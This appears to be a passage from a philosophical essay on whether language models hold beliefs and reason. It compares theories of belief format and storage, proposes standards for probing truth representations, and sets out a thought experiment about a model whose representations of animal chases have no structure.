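Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence on how people acquire beliefs includes experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. In one, people read a crime report in which false statements appeared in red, and some had to do a distracting task at the same time. When the false statements made the crime seem worse, the distracted readers recommended much longer prison sentences, as though they had believed what they knew to be false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people automatically accept a statement when they understand it, and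 need further effort to reject it.

On storage, they argue that people keep beliefs in separate groups that can contradict one another. David Lewis described believing that a street in Princeton ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were parallel. He used the beliefs in different situations and didn't notice the conflict. On change, they cite research on cognitive dissonance showing that people who notice a clash between a belief and their own conduct often revise the belief to remove their discomfort.

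These findings are strong evidence against the view that psychology needs no internal states. They are weaker evidence against Schwitzgebel's view, because he can accept that the mechanisms exist and say that they explain why people have their dispositions. They also don't show that the stored states have the structure of sentences, since a reader could accept a red statement automatically whatever format the memory had. The stronger evidence on format is that people are slower to reject "penguins fly" when it follows logically from what they have just read.

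The reply raises another problem for artificial networks. If the laws of human psychology define belief, a system that stored and revised information better than humans do might not count as a believer. Chalmers considers this definition too narrow and thinks we could simply introduce a broader term.

### Four standards for a model's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed an intermediate position in 2024. Unlike dispositionalists, they require an internal representation, but it need not resemble a sentence. They argue that a representation in a language model should meet four standards to a sufficient degree to count as belief-like.

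- Accuracy. On subjects that the model can be expected to know about, the representation should mostly agree with the facts.
- Coherence. A model that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false.
- Uniformity. The model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on chemistry.
- Use. The representation should affect what the model does.

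The standards work best together. A probe could be accurate on many subjects while detecting popular opinion, and the probe of Burns and colleagues could be coherent while detecting the word "banana". The truth probes that failed when the researchers inserted "not" lacked coherence. Feng's propositional probes do well on accuracy in their small world, and swapping activity within their 50 dimensions changed the model's answers, which is evidence of use. But the probes can't express "Alice does not live in Laos", so nobody can test their coherence.

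Coherence may also require some structure. A model could store "P" and "not P" as unrelated patterns and learn separately, for each pair, that one excludes the other. To stay coherent about statements that are new to it, though, it needs some general way to get from a statement to its negation. This requirement is much weaker than a full language of thought, but Fodor relied on the same kind of consideration.

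### Reasoning or association

A model might have beliefs and still not reason from one to another. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models only associate, and they base this on what it takes to change a train of thought. Someone who becomes ill after eating a certain fish may feel sick at its smell, and learning that the fish was not to blame won't help. Smelling the fish repeatedly without becoming ill can weaken the link (extinction), and pairing the smell with something pleasant can replace the bad response (counterconditioning). If only these methods, and not reasons, can change a mental step, the step is probably an association.

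They then consider ways to change a language model's output. They think more training on text resembles extinction. A model that has learned only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until enough other text weakens the connection. Training on people's ratings seems to them more like counterconditioning, since low scores discourage an answer. Raising the "temperature" setting makes the output more random but doesn't act on any particular step.

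A model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 in a conversation can give 9 as the partner of 4. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this does not look much like association, which makes conversation the difficult case for their view. They reply that a model's beliefs are in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing it reads there can become a belief. They also hold that a thinker can act only on reasons it believes, which would mean the model cannot be acting on the pairs as reasons.

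Reasoning does not have to leave a permanent trace. Some people with damage to the hippocampus can't form lasting memories, yet they can follow an argument for a few minutes and change their answer for the reasons it gives. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim about weights, but he also recognises active judgments, which he places in a network's activity.

The comparison with conditioning is also weak because how a system learned a step does not determine what kind of step it is. Li and Webb's networks learned by ordinary prediction, but many came to rely on roles that did not depend on particular items.

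The argument is more persuasive about facts stored in the weights than about facts in the prompt. GPT-3's one-way recall looks like association, which can also be stronger in one direction than the other. This limit doesn't apply to facts in the prompt, so a single model may retrieve facts largely by association and then work on them in a more structured way.

### A correct answer without structure

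Suppose a model processes sentences about four animals: a dog, a cat, a fox and a goose. Any of them can chase any other, which makes 12 possible chases. The model has a separate pattern of activity for each chase, and the 12 patterns have nothing in common. Given the sentence "The dog chased the cat", it correctly answers that the dog did the chasing, infers that the cat was in danger, and advises the owner to keep the dog indoors. It does equally well with the other 11 chases.

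Fodor would compare the model to a traveller with a phrase book. It has a state that stands for the dog's chasing the cat, but no part of that state stands for the dog. Damage could remove the thought that the cat chased the dog and leave the thought that the dog chased the cat intact. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would deny that the model has a belief here, because on their theory a belief needs a structured representation. Gottlieb and colleagues would add that the steps from the pattern to the answers must be associations, since the pattern has no structure for them to depend on.

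Churchland doesn't require representations to have parts, but he does require their arrangement in the space to reflect how the things they represent resemble each other. The space fails this requirement if the pattern for the dog chasing the cat is no closer to the pattern for the fox chasing the cat than to the one for the goose chasing the dog. He too would then have reason to think that the model understands little. Smolensky would find a conjunctive code instead of roles and fillers.

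Schwitzgebel would look at what the model does and might say it believes*, or nearly believes*, that the dog chased the cat. Chalmers could enter the judgment in a thought log, because the pattern carries the right information and has the right effects. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably accept that the model is accurate and uses the pattern. They would want to know whether the model also rejects false statements about the chase, and whether it marks all 12 as true in the same way.

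Adding a wolf makes eight more chases possible. A model with reusable parts could represent all eight once it had a pattern for the wolf. This model needs eight new patterns, and until it learns them it will not be able to report that the wolf is chasing the cat. This failure is behavioural, so it matters to Schwitzgebel as well as to Fodor. Schwitzgebel could still say that the model believes* that the dog chased the cat, but he would have to add that it lacks some of the dispositions that usually come with that belief.
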